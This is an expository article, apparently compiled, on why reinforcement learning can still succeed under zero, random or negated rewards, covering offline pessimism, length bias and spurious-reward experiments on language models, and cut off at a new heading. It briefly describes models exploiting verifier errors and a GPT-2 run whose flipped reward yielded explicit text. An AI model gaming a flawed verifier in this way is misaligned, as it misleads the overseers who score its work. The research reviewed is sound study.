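# Reinforcement learning that succeeds under random, negated or spurious rewards

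## What reward is supposed to do, and the ways it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a computer program to choose actions. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Designers define the reward to reflect the goal of the task, and practitioners consider these methods sensitive to mistakes in the reward. Since 2023, however, researchers have reported good performance after training with rewards that were unrelated to the task or that punished success.

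In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling over. They trained on recordings of hoppers in motion, but replaced the reward for each recorded step with zero, a random number, or the negative of the true reward. The resulting controllers still hopped, often better than the controllers that had produced the recordings.

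The other result is from *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised for mathematics, and rewarded its answers at random, with even odds. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

The robot and the language model have little in common except that they were both trained on a wrong reward, meaning one that differs from the reward people use to judge the result. Understanding why either outcome is odd requires a little theory.

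### States, policies and returns

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process. At each moment the environment is in some state $s$, which for the hopper means the positions and speeds of its joints. The agent picks an action $a$, here the forces at the joints. The environment pays out a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the reward it can expect to collect from a given state onward:

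$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The sum inside the brackets is the discounted return. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest value from the states where the task usually starts.

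An online learner gathers its own experience during this search, so if it overestimates an action, it will try the action and observe the poor result. Offline reinforcement learning lacks this check because the learner trains on a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each of the form $(s,a,r,s')$, and does not act in the environment until training is over. Li and colleagues worked offline and changed only the $r$ in each record, so the altered dataset still showed accurately what earlier controllers had done and which states followed.

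The same terms apply to a language model in a simpler form. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole response $y$ can count as one action, and the policy is the model, which assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every response, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with an answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the name RLVR to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the model DeepSeek-R1.

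Training then raises the average reward $J(\theta)$ by following its gradient, the direction in weight space in which the average rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

To estimate the policy gradient, the algorithm samples a response, computes the change in weights that would make that response more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and averages over many samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate less noisy and leaves the average unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the response.

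Most of the language-model experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward, which serves as the baseline, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect. GRPO also has a clipping rule, which stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, so its average update can differ from the formula above.

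### Kinds of wrong reward

Wrong rewards differ in how much information about the task they contain. Someone who knows that a reward has been negated can recover the true reward completely, but a reward that is always zero contains no information about the task.

| Wrong reward | How experimenters compute it | Information left about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same number for every step or response | None |
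| Random, per step | A separate random number for each recorded step | None |
| Random, per response | One coin flip for the whole response | None |
| Negated | The true reward with its sign reversed, or 1 for every incorrect answer and 0 for every correct one | All of it, with the wrong sign |
| Formatting | 1 for any response with something in the answer box | Whether the response follows the layout instruction |
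| Wrong labels | 1 for matching one particular incorrect answer | Some, if the incorrect answer lies near the correct one |

A constant reward can favour some behaviours over others when episodes can end early. If every step gives the same positive reward, a hopper that stays upright collects more than one that falls, so the reward favours balance. A constant negative reward favours falling at once. The random rewards used by Li and colleagues lay between 0 and 1, so they would have had the same effect as a positive constant. But when training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the terminal transitions, the records that mark the end of an episode, from the hopper data, which prevents this effect.

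The two random rewards also behave differently in practice. If each step's reward is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards over a recorded run of 1,000 steps add up to about 500, with a standard deviation of only about 9, so any two runs of that length look almost equally good. A single coin flip for a whole response does not average out this way, because hundreds of tokens, good and bad, become more or less likely together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define this reward as 1 or 0 with probability one half each, independently of both prompt and response.

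Negating a reward is different from rewarding wrong labels. The "inverted" reward in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives 1 for any incorrect answer. Under GRPO this exactly reverses the sign of the advantage, since subtracting the group mean from $1-r$ gives the negative of what one gets from $r$, and the standard deviation does not change. Shao and colleagues used a milder reward. They took the model's most common answer to each training question, kept only the questions on which that answer was wrong, and gave 1 for matching it. A response with a different wrong answer, or with no readable answer, received 0. They plausibly hypothesize that many of these labels are close to the correct answer, so that matching them takes largely correct reasoning.

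With rewards of 0 and 1, a single number covers several of these cases. Gupta and Joshi write $\rho^{+}$ for the share of incorrect answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^{-}$ for the share of correct answers that it rejects, and define

$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

This $J$, which is unrelated to the objective $J(\theta)$, equals the average reward of a correct answer minus the average reward of an incorrect one. A perfect verifier has $J=1$. A rule-based checker that the survey cites rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no incorrect ones, so its $J$ is about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so its $J$ is about 0.50. The coin flip and a biased coin both have $J=0$ because each gives correct and incorrect answers the same average reward. Full inversion has $J=-1$.

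The number applies only where errors depend solely on whether the answer is correct. A formatting reward breaks that condition because the model can learn to produce the format, and so does any other error the model can learn to trigger. In one controlled arithmetic experiment in the survey, a verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

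### What should happen under a random or negated reward

Suppose the reward is random, with mean $p$, and independent of the response. Then the average reward is $p$ whatever the model writes. Every policy is equally good, $J(\theta)$ is flat, and a flat function has zero gradient. The policy-gradient formula gives the same answer step by step. Independence lets one pull the reward out of the expectation, and what remains is the derivative of a sum of probabilities, which always equals 1:

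$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=p\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=p\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=p\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The same argument applies to the hopper. If the reward averages one half per step and the process never ends, every policy has the value $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, or 50 at $\gamma=0.99$, so maximising the return does not favour running over lying on the floor.

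Shao and colleagues point out that rewarding responses by coin flip doesn't favour correct answers, even when the model already gets most answers right. GRPO compares each response with its group, and if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones.

Under random rewards the expected update is zero, but single updates rarely are. Suppose a group has two responses and a separate fair coin flip sets the reward for each. Half the time the coins agree and the update is zero. A quarter of the time the first response gains probability at the expense of the second, and a quarter of the time the reverse happens. With eight responses the coins all agree in only one group out of 128, so nearly every group changes the model. A constant reward, by contrast, gives an update of exactly zero every time under GRPO, and Shao and colleagues confirmed that a model trained on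 it did not change. With random rewards a single run may wander, and the theory predicts only that the average of many runs will show no trend. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues likewise expect a flat training curve when averaged over random seeds, but only for algorithms that estimate the true gradient without bias, which excludes GRPO because of its clipping and normalisation.

Training on a negated reward should make performance worse, not just leave it flat. Negating every reward negates the value of every policy, so the best policy under the negated reward is the worst under the true one. An online learner that successfully optimized the negated reward would therefore perform as badly as possible on the true one.

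Work on noisy verifiers mostly supports these expectations. The theory that Gupta and Joshi review predicts learning at a speed proportional to $J$ when $J$ is positive, aimless drift at zero, and collapse below zero. Experiments on code generation agree. In another experiment they cite, researchers reversed the reward on a fixed share of the training questions. With 40% reversed ($J=0.2$), the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with no reversals. At 50%, it learned nothing. The scaling is only approximate, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. Even so, these results make it less likely that every language model would show the 21.4-point gain under a reward with $J=0$.

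### A sign error in 2019

An accident at OpenAI shows the ordinary case, in which the sign of the reward decided the outcome. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, a second network learned to predict their choices, and its score $r$ became the reward. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model $\rho$:

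$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers write that this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. This makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole of $R$, so that the second restored the penalty to its correct sign. Training now favoured the lowest-rated text that was still fluent, which the researchers describe as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They had told labellers to rate sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations very low, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished.

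This was a single unplanned run, and the paper gives no measurements of it. It is still a useful contrast with the 2025 experiments because the setup was similar. A pretrained language model was trained online with PPO, the clipped algorithm from which GRPO descends. A negated reward can evidently still harm a model trained this way. The reward in the 2019 run separated good from bad among texts that GPT-2 could readily write, and when its sign was flipped, the model learned to write the bad ones.

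Even there, the output did not depend on the reward alone. The optimal policy for an objective of this kind is proportional to $\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the original model and the exponential term reweights its texts by reward. Reversing the sign of $r$ shifts weight toward the texts it previously penalized, but the output stayed fluent because pretraining still determined which texts were likely to begin with.

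Besides the reward, five things can shape the result of training. The first is the data. If the recordings contain mostly competent hopping, a learner that stays close to them will hop. The second is the environment, whose rules may, for instance, end an episode when the robot falls, so that better runs leave longer records. The third is the algorithm, which may add its own bias, for example through the low values that offline methods assign to actions missing from the dataset, or through clipping in GRPO. The fourth is the starting model, which already has behaviors from pretraining; Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers before any reinforcement learning. The fifth is measurement. A benchmark score can overstate ability if the pretraining data contained the questions, and the gain from training can look too large if the starting score was too low. Shao and colleagues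 found the starting score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to the prompt that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise it substantially without any training.

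## How pessimism and limited data steer offline learning whatever the reward says

Li and colleagues attribute the hopper result to the combination of the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms assign low value to unrecorded actions, which gives the agent an incentive to stay within the recorded behaviour over the long run. The researchers call this incentive the survival instinct. In many datasets, an agent can stay within the recorded behaviour for long only by acting competently, a property they call positive data bias. When the survival instinct and positive data bias are both present, the reward labels have little effect on what the agent learns.

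### Why offline algorithms are pessimistic

An offline learner must estimate the value of actions that nobody recorded. Suppose that for some posture of the hopper the dataset contains only gentle pushes. The value estimate usually comes from a neural network, which outputs a number for a violent push as well, and no record corrects that number. If it is too high, a learner that picks the highest-valued action will pick the violent push because of the error. The error also spreads, because algorithms compute the value of an action from the value of the state that follows it:

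$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

One overvalued action makes every action that leads to it look good too, and an offline learner cannot try the overvalued action to discover the error.

Designers respond with various forms of pessimism, which assign low value to actions that may lead outside the data support. The data support consists of the state-action pairs that have a positive probability of appearing in the dataset.

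| Form of pessimism | How it discourages unfamiliar actions | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for rarity | Subtracts an amount from the reward that grows as the number of records shrinks | PEVI, VI-LCB, MOPO |
| Pruning | Removes actions with too few records, or treats them as leading to a permanent bad state | PPI, PQI, MOReL |
| Adversarial training | Judges each policy by an unfavourable value function or model that still fits the data | ATAC, PSPI, ARMOR, CPPO |
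| Value penalty | Pushes down the estimated value of unrecorded actions during training | CQL |
| Behaviour regularisation | Keeps the policy close to the recorded choices | IQL |

PEVI applies a rarity penalty by subtracting $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ from the reward, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of records of action $a$ in state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. At $\beta=1$, an action with 100 records loses 0.1 and an action with one record loses 1. An action with no records gets a preset minimum value.

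ATAC, the algorithm behind the hopper results, trains two networks with opposed objectives. The critic is trained to rate the current policy as far below the recorded actions as possible, with a penalty for contradicting the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy network is trained to maximise its value under this unfavourable estimate. The penalty tightly constrains the critic's values for recorded actions, but the critic can still output very low values for unrecorded ones.

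All these methods in effect maximise a lower bound on performance, which their designers intended as protection against estimation errors. The earlier guarantees for offline reinforcement learning assume that the reward labels are correct. Li and colleagues asked what these algorithms do when the labels are wrong.

### Staying in the data as a constraint

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of a state-action pair in the data distribution. Li and colleagues define a cost that is 1 wherever the data have no mass:

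$$c_\mu(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\mu(s,a)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, trained on a wrong reward $\tilde r$, approximately solves the following problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\;V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}(d_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c_\mu}(d_0)\le 0$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. $V^{\pi}_{c_\mu}(d_0)$ is an ordinary value with the cost in place of the reward, so it is the expected discounted number of steps the policy spends outside the data support. Because the cost is never negative, only policies that never leave the support can satisfy the constraint. The agent maximises the wrong reward, but only among those policies. The constraint is implicit in the algorithms and follows from the low values they assign outside the data.

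The proof rests on the Lagrangian, a standard device that replaces a constraint with a charge for breaking it. The charge turns the reward into

$$\tilde r(s,a)-\lambda\,c_\mu(s,a)$$

The penalised reward equals the label in the dataset on the data support, where the cost is zero, and is lower by $\lambda$ outside it. If $\lambda$ is large enough, maximising this reward amounts to obeying the constraint.

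Suppose a task has a fixed number of steps $H$ and each reward lies between −1 and 1. A run that stays in the data then collects at least $-H$, and a run that leaves collects at most $H-\lambda$. Li and colleagues set the multiplier to $\lambda=2H+1$ for this case, which is large enough to make every run that leaves worse than every run that stays.

The dataset does not determine the reward outside its support. Li and colleagues call an algorithm $R$-admissible if, given enough data, its policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, under every reward function that matches the labels on the support and takes values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. Pessimistic algorithms can be admissible because they already plan for very low rewards outside the support. The penalised reward is one of these reward functions, provided that $R$ is at least $\lambda+1$. An admissible algorithm therefore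 does well under the penalised reward, which it can do only by rarely leaving the data. Li and colleagues argue that nine existing algorithms are admissible, including ATAC and PSPI, though they only sketch the argument for MOPO.

In tasks without a fixed end, a policy might leave the data so late, or with such small probability, that the discounted cost is tiny but the gain in reward is not. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small violation $\delta$ and write $\kappa(\delta)$ for the most extra reward $\tilde r$ a policy could gain by using that allowance. The multiplier then never needs to exceed $\kappa(\delta)/\delta$, and the algorithm has to be $(K/\delta+2)$-admissible, where $K$ is an upper limit on $\kappa$. This can require a lot of pessimism. At $\gamma=0.9$ the largest possible $K$ is 20, so with $\delta=0.1$ the algorithm must allow for rewards as low as −202 outside the data,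 even though no real reward falls below −1.

### How much pessimism is enough

Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the negated reward is −0.5 at every recorded step. Staying in the data for ever is worth

$$\frac{-0.5}{1-0.9}=-5$$

Leaving after two steps is worth $-0.5-0.45=-0.95$ for those steps, plus $0.9^2=0.81$ times the value the algorithm assigns to the outside. If rewards cannot fall below −1, the worst possible value is $-1/(1-0.9)=-10$. A strongly pessimistic algorithm assigns that value to the outside, so leaving is worth $-0.95-8.1=-9.05$, which is less than the −5 for staying, and the agent stays. If the algorithm instead values the outside at 0, leaving is worth −0.95 and the agent leaves. The break-even outside value is −5, the same as the value of staying.

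The Lagrangian gives the same result. An agent that leaves after two steps and never returns spends $0.81/(1-0.9)=8.1$ discounted steps outside. Every step has a reward of −0.5, and each step outside has an additional penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, so the total is $-5-0.5\times 8.1=-9.05$.

The same calculation for other rewards shows which ones need pessimism most.

| Reward per recorded step | Stay for ever | Leave after two steps, outside valued at −10 | Leave after two steps, outside valued at 0 |
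|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (negated) | −5 | −9.05 | −0.95 |
| 0 (zero) | 0 | −8.1 | 0 |
| +0.5 (average of the random rewards) | +5 | −7.15 | +0.95 |

Staying is better in every row when the outside is valued at −10. When the outside is valued at 0, staying is better only under the positive reward, quitting is better under the negated reward, and the two tie under the zero reward. In their implementation of ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues let value estimates fall as low as twice the worst possible return, which is −200 or lower at a discount of 0.99.

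### When staying in the data means doing well

The survival instinct keeps the agent within the behaviour covered by the data but does not make it competent. Among the policies that stay there, training still selects those that score best on the wrong reward. If a dataset contained full episodes of both fast hopping and standing still, a negated reward would favour standing still. Good results therefore require that even the worst of these policies perform fairly well.

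Li and colleagues measure that room as follows. Let $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ be a set of possible wrong rewards, $r$ the true reward and $\pi^*$ the optimal policy under it. Let $\Pi^{\dagger}_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the policies that solve the constrained problem for $\tilde r$ to within $\delta$. The data distribution is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, for all $\delta\ge 0$,

$$\max_{\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi^{\dagger}_{\tilde r}(\delta)}\;V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-V^{\pi}_r(d_0)\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

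One takes the least helpful wrong reward in the set, finds the worst policy it could lead a surviving agent to adopt, and measures how far that policy falls short of the optimum under the true reward. If the optimum is worth 10 and that policy is worth 8, then $\epsilon=2$ and the bias is 0.5. If that policy is optimal, the bias is infinite.

Data from an optimal policy have infinite positive bias for any wrong reward between −1 and 1, because the only way to stay in the data is to act optimally. Data from a nearly optimal expert also have a strong bias if the expert's policy is deterministic. Shin, Dragan and Brown had seen offline algorithms learn from random or zero rewards, and suspected that on expert data the algorithms were in effect imitating the expert. The result for optimal policies supports their conjecture.

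Even slight randomness in the expert's actions can break the guarantee. Suppose a driver brakes correctly 99% of the time and accelerates by mistake 1% of the time. A learner that copies these frequencies will make the mistake about as rarely as the driver did. But both actions are in the data's support, so a negated reward can lead a surviving agent to make the mistake every time, provided that what follows is also in the data. Imitation can therefore succeed on data that lacks positive bias. In practice, a penalty on rare actions would reduce the problem, since the data contain few examples of the mistake.

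Even data from poor collectors can have a positive bias. Length bias arises when longer recorded trajectories are better. The hopper's episodes end when it falls or tilts too far, so even a mediocre controller produces long episodes only when it keeps its balance. Li and colleagues give a sufficient condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps. If every full-length recorded episode comes within some margin of the optimal return, the bias is one divided by that margin, so a margin of 5 points gives a bias of 1/5. The short episodes may be arbitrarily bad, because an agent that follows them runs out of data.

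People often create this pattern when they collect data. When a supervisor takes over before a robot does damage, the dataset never shows what the robot's bad actions would have led to. In medicine, only qualified people make the recorded decisions. In tasks with a goal, experimenters commonly stop an attempt that has taken too long. Li and colleagues prove that such interventions produce length bias if, for instance, recording stops whenever the reward drops too far below its maximum, or whenever an action would rule out a good outcome later.

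The way a dataset marks the end of an episode matters as much as the behaviour in it. To the algorithm, a terminal flag means that the agent stays in the final state forever, so reaching that state counts as surviving. If a hopper dataset flags a fall as terminal, the agent can stay in the data by falling, which is why Li and colleagues removed those records. In tasks with a goal, they flagged success as terminal, so the agent stays in the data longest by reaching the goal. Their wrong-reward learners therefore got some information about the goal from the flags, although they got none from the rewards.

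### The theorem and its two corollaries

Combining the two parts gives the main theorem. If the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased, then for any wrong reward in the set the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$V^{\pi^*}_r(d_0)-V^{\hat\pi}_r(d_0)\;\le\;\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

where $\iota=\delta+\kappa(\delta)$ plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The left side uses the true reward, which the algorithm never saw. The argument is short once the earlier steps are in place: pessimism puts the learned policy among the near-solutions of the constrained problem, and positive bias means that none of those is far from optimal.

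The theorem assumes that the data cover the optimal policy. This means that the ratio $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ must be bounded, where $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair. The data need not come from one policy, contain every action, or show optimal behaviour often. The assumption also guarantees that the constrained problem has a solution, because the optimal policy visits only pairs that the data cover.

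As a corollary, Li and colleagues call offline reinforcement learning doubly robust because, given coverage, it finds a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. A correct reward also fits the definition of positive bias, since if the rewards in $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ rank policies exactly as the true reward does, any dataset that covers the optimal policy counts as infinitely positively biased with respect to them. The theory gives no guarantee when the reward is wrong and the data lack positive bias.

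They also call it intrinsically safe. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can stay within them, the learned policy will rarely visit unsafe states, whatever the reward labels. The people who collected the data need not have behaved safely, because one can delete the unsafe records afterwards. But deleting them can remove the only recorded way past some point, leaving no policy that can stay within the remaining data.

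For tasks without a fixed end, the safety guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It bounds a discounted average of the probability that the agent has left the data:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr\big(\text{the agent has left the data by step }t\big)\;\le\;\iota$$

If an agent is certain to leave at step $k$, the left side equals $\gamma^{k}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that always leaves after about 300 steps therefore satisfies a bound of 0.05. The version for a fixed number of steps avoids this problem because it bounds the probability of leaving at any point in the episode.

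### A grid world with a key and lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an agent on a five-by-five grid. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right, and has 20 steps to reach a key. The true reward is +1 for first reaching the key, 0 for staying there, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other action. The dataset's 500 episodes consist of 100 copies of an optimal route and 400 copies of a route into the lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava, but continued to the last step if it reached the key and stayed there.

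The researchers compared PEVI with behaviour cloning, which copies the most frequent recorded action in each state and acts at random in unfamiliar ones. The most frequent actions led behaviour cloning into the lava, and it scored −1.19. PEVI reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible return, with the true, zero, random and negated rewards. The negated reward gives +1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key, so PEVI did the opposite of what it was rewarded for when trained on it.

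PEVI's calculation shows why. It works backwards from the last step. The dataset contains no action from the state in which a lava episode stopped, so PEVI gives that state its minimum value. Suppose the reward is zero, $\beta=1$, and the agent touches lava with ten steps left. The minimum value is then −11. On the route to the key, each of the ten remaining steps has 100 records and carries a penalty of 0.1, for a total of 1. Under the negated reward the minimum is −12, and the bonus of 1 for touching lava is far too small to make up the difference.

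The rarity penalty alone would have favoured the lava. After the two routes part, each step toward the lava has 400 records and a penalty of $\beta/20$, while each step toward the key has 100 records and a penalty of $\beta/10$. The low value where the records stop outweighs this difference, and PEVI propagates that value back to the actions that led there.

Behaviour cloning fails because it does not estimate what follows an action. Every move on the lava route is the most common choice in the data until the records end, so copying recorded actions one at a time is not enough to keep the agent within the data over the long run. It would be enough if every record were a complete episode, with no interventions or time limits.

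The conditions of this demonstration favoured the result. A fifth of the dataset was already optimal, and the researchers set PEVI's minimum value separately for each reward, below the lowest return that reward allows. They also introduced the length bias on purpose. The environment lets the agent walk through lava, so they could have recorded those episodes for all 20 steps. PEVI could then also have stayed in the data by taking the lava route, and the negated reward would probably have led it to do so.

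### Constant rewards when the learner can explore

For an online learner, the sign of a constant reward decides whether the hopper should stay upright or fall at once. Suppose every step pays a constant $c$ until the episode ends, after which the agent receives nothing. An episode of $T$ steps is worth

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, a two-step episode is worth 1.9 and an endless one 10 if $c=+1$, but −1.9 and −10 if $c=-1$. The constant affects whether the agent prefers to continue because ending the episode has an implicit reward of zero, just as the algorithm valued the outside at 0 in the earlier example. Offline pessimism replaces that zero with a very low number, so the agent has a reason to continue under either sign.

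Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this effect in adversarial imitation learning. In that method, a discriminator network learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. If $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a step came from the expert, one common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative and so acts as a survival bonus. Another is $\log D$, which is never positive and so encourages the learner to end the episode.

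To isolate the effect, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed an untrained discriminator at $D=0.5$ for every step, which made the reward $-\log(1-D)$ a positive constant with no information about the expert. A learner trained on this reward without demonstrations still scored about 1,000 on the hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than behaviour cloning in the same comparison. Survival alone could account for most of this score, because the hopper's true reward includes 1 point for every step it stays upright. A robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode would score about the same.

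The same bonus does harm in tasks the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. A trained discriminator gives these two moves rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48, and gives about 0 for moving back from the second state to the first. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's direct route has a return of 0.77. Going back once before finishing has a return of about 1.06, so the learner gets more reward by taking a detour than by copying the expert. In a simulated robot-arm task, a learner with this reward failed completely even with 600 expert demonstrations.

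Their remedy was to have the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, so that ending no longer has a default value of zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors survival bias and termination bias. It also points out that a learned reward for ending can still hinder learning in tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success.

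### Limits of the theory

The theorem assumes that the algorithm can find a policy that stays in the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge ignoring how hard this search is. In practice, imperfectly trained neural networks do it. Their proofs of admissibility also treat tasks with finitely many states and actions, whereas the hopper's joint positions and speeds are continuous. For several algorithms, they altered the allowed range of values or added a learned reward. The error bounds also shrink slowly as the dataset grows. ATAC's bound falls with the cube root of the dataset size, so halving it takes eight times as much data, although they did not try to make these bounds tight.

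Positive data bias is also hard to verify in advance, so for now the theory is better at explaining successes than predicting them. The definition compares policies by the true reward, which a user with wrong labels doesn't have. The researchers propose an empirical estimate, but it requires training agents on wrong rewards and then scoring them with the true one. They leave measuring the bias without running offline algorithms for future work.

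In theory, diverse data can make offline learning more vulnerable to a wrong reward. Adding new kinds of behaviour to a dataset can only enlarge the set of policies that stay within it. This may let the learner find a better policy if the reward is correct, but it gives the learner more bad policies to choose from if the reward is wrong. Li and colleagues argue that the usual advice to collect data that are as exploratory as possible can backfire when good reward labels are unavailable.

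The bias can also work against what the user wants. Suppose the grid-world recordings had stopped whenever the agent reached the key and continued otherwise. With the true reward, $\beta=1$ and ten steps left, PEVI's minimum value is −21. The reward of 1 for the key could not offset this, so PEVI would avoid the key even though every label was correct. This is consistent with double robustness, because such a dataset does not cover an optimal policy that reaches the key and stays there. But it shows how heavily double robustness depends on the coverage assumption, and Li and colleagues warn that the right reward will not produce the right behaviour when the data conflict with the user's intention.

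One-sided data can be an advantage where collecting examples of failure would be unethical. A designer could, in principle, train a system to avoid harming patients without first recording harm to patients, or to avoid hateful speech without assembling examples of it. The same mechanism also preserves social biases. If a lender's records contain no approved loans for applicants from a certain district, a new reward for fair treatment changes the labels on the recorded decisions but adds no record of an approval, so a pessimistic learner will continue to refuse those applicants. Li and colleagues conclude that relabelling cannot easily correct such biases, and they urge dataset collectors to document how they gathered and cleaned the data.

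## Experiments with zero, random and negated rewards in offline learning

On standard benchmarks, offline learning with wrong rewards has both succeeded and failed. The first evidence came from researchers working on other problems.

### Constant rewards before 2023

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted to learn rewards from people's comparisons of recorded clips. They needed to test this on tasks in which the reward matters, so they first checked how well offline algorithms do without informative rewards. They replaced every reward in 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks, with either zero or the dataset's average reward.

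On many datasets, replacing the true reward with a constant made little difference. The algorithm advantage-weighted regression (AWR), trained on hopper data from a partly trained controller, scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zero. In a small maze, however, its score fell from 104 to about 56 with either constant, and in a larger maze it fell from 135 to between 30 and 35. The maze data show an agent travelling between random points, so a trained agent can keep to the behaviour in the data without ever heading for the target.

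AWR's update rule explains part of this. The algorithm imitates recorded actions, but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat R(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat R(s,a)$ is the return recorded after the action, $V(s)$ is the estimated return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, the exponent is zero, every action has weight 1, and AWR becomes behaviour cloning. If all rewards equal a positive constant, actions followed by longer episodes get more weight. Shin and colleagues concluded that the end of an episode reveals information about the task even when the rewards contain none. Li and colleagues later analysed this effect as length bias.

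Li and colleagues describe the earlier work as a test of random and zero rewards, but the text of that work defines only zero and average rewards. Its results include a column headed "random", but the scores in that column are the same for all five hopper datasets. This suggests that they are the score of a random policy, not of agents trained on random rewards.

The evidence on expert data is also weaker than it looks. With the true reward, AWR scored 572 on expert hopper data, about half its score on the partly trained controller's data. Because AWR did so poorly even with good data and a correct reward, we can learn little from a similar score with a constant reward. Each figure is also an average of only three runs.

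Shin and colleagues also built a dataset in which the outcome depended on the reward. They recorded 1,000 random runs of a cart with a hinged pole, all 200 steps long so that length carried no information. They used these recordings and rewards learned from preferences to train one agent to balance the pole and two to spin it in opposite directions. The balancing agent kept the pole up for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the data. One spinning agent turned it clockwise for 128 steps and the other turned it counter-clockwise for 190, compared with about 72 each way in the data. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes a search for tasks on which constant rewards fail, so the observation that such rewards can work is about two years older than the survival-instinct explanation.

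### Giving unlabelled data the lowest reward

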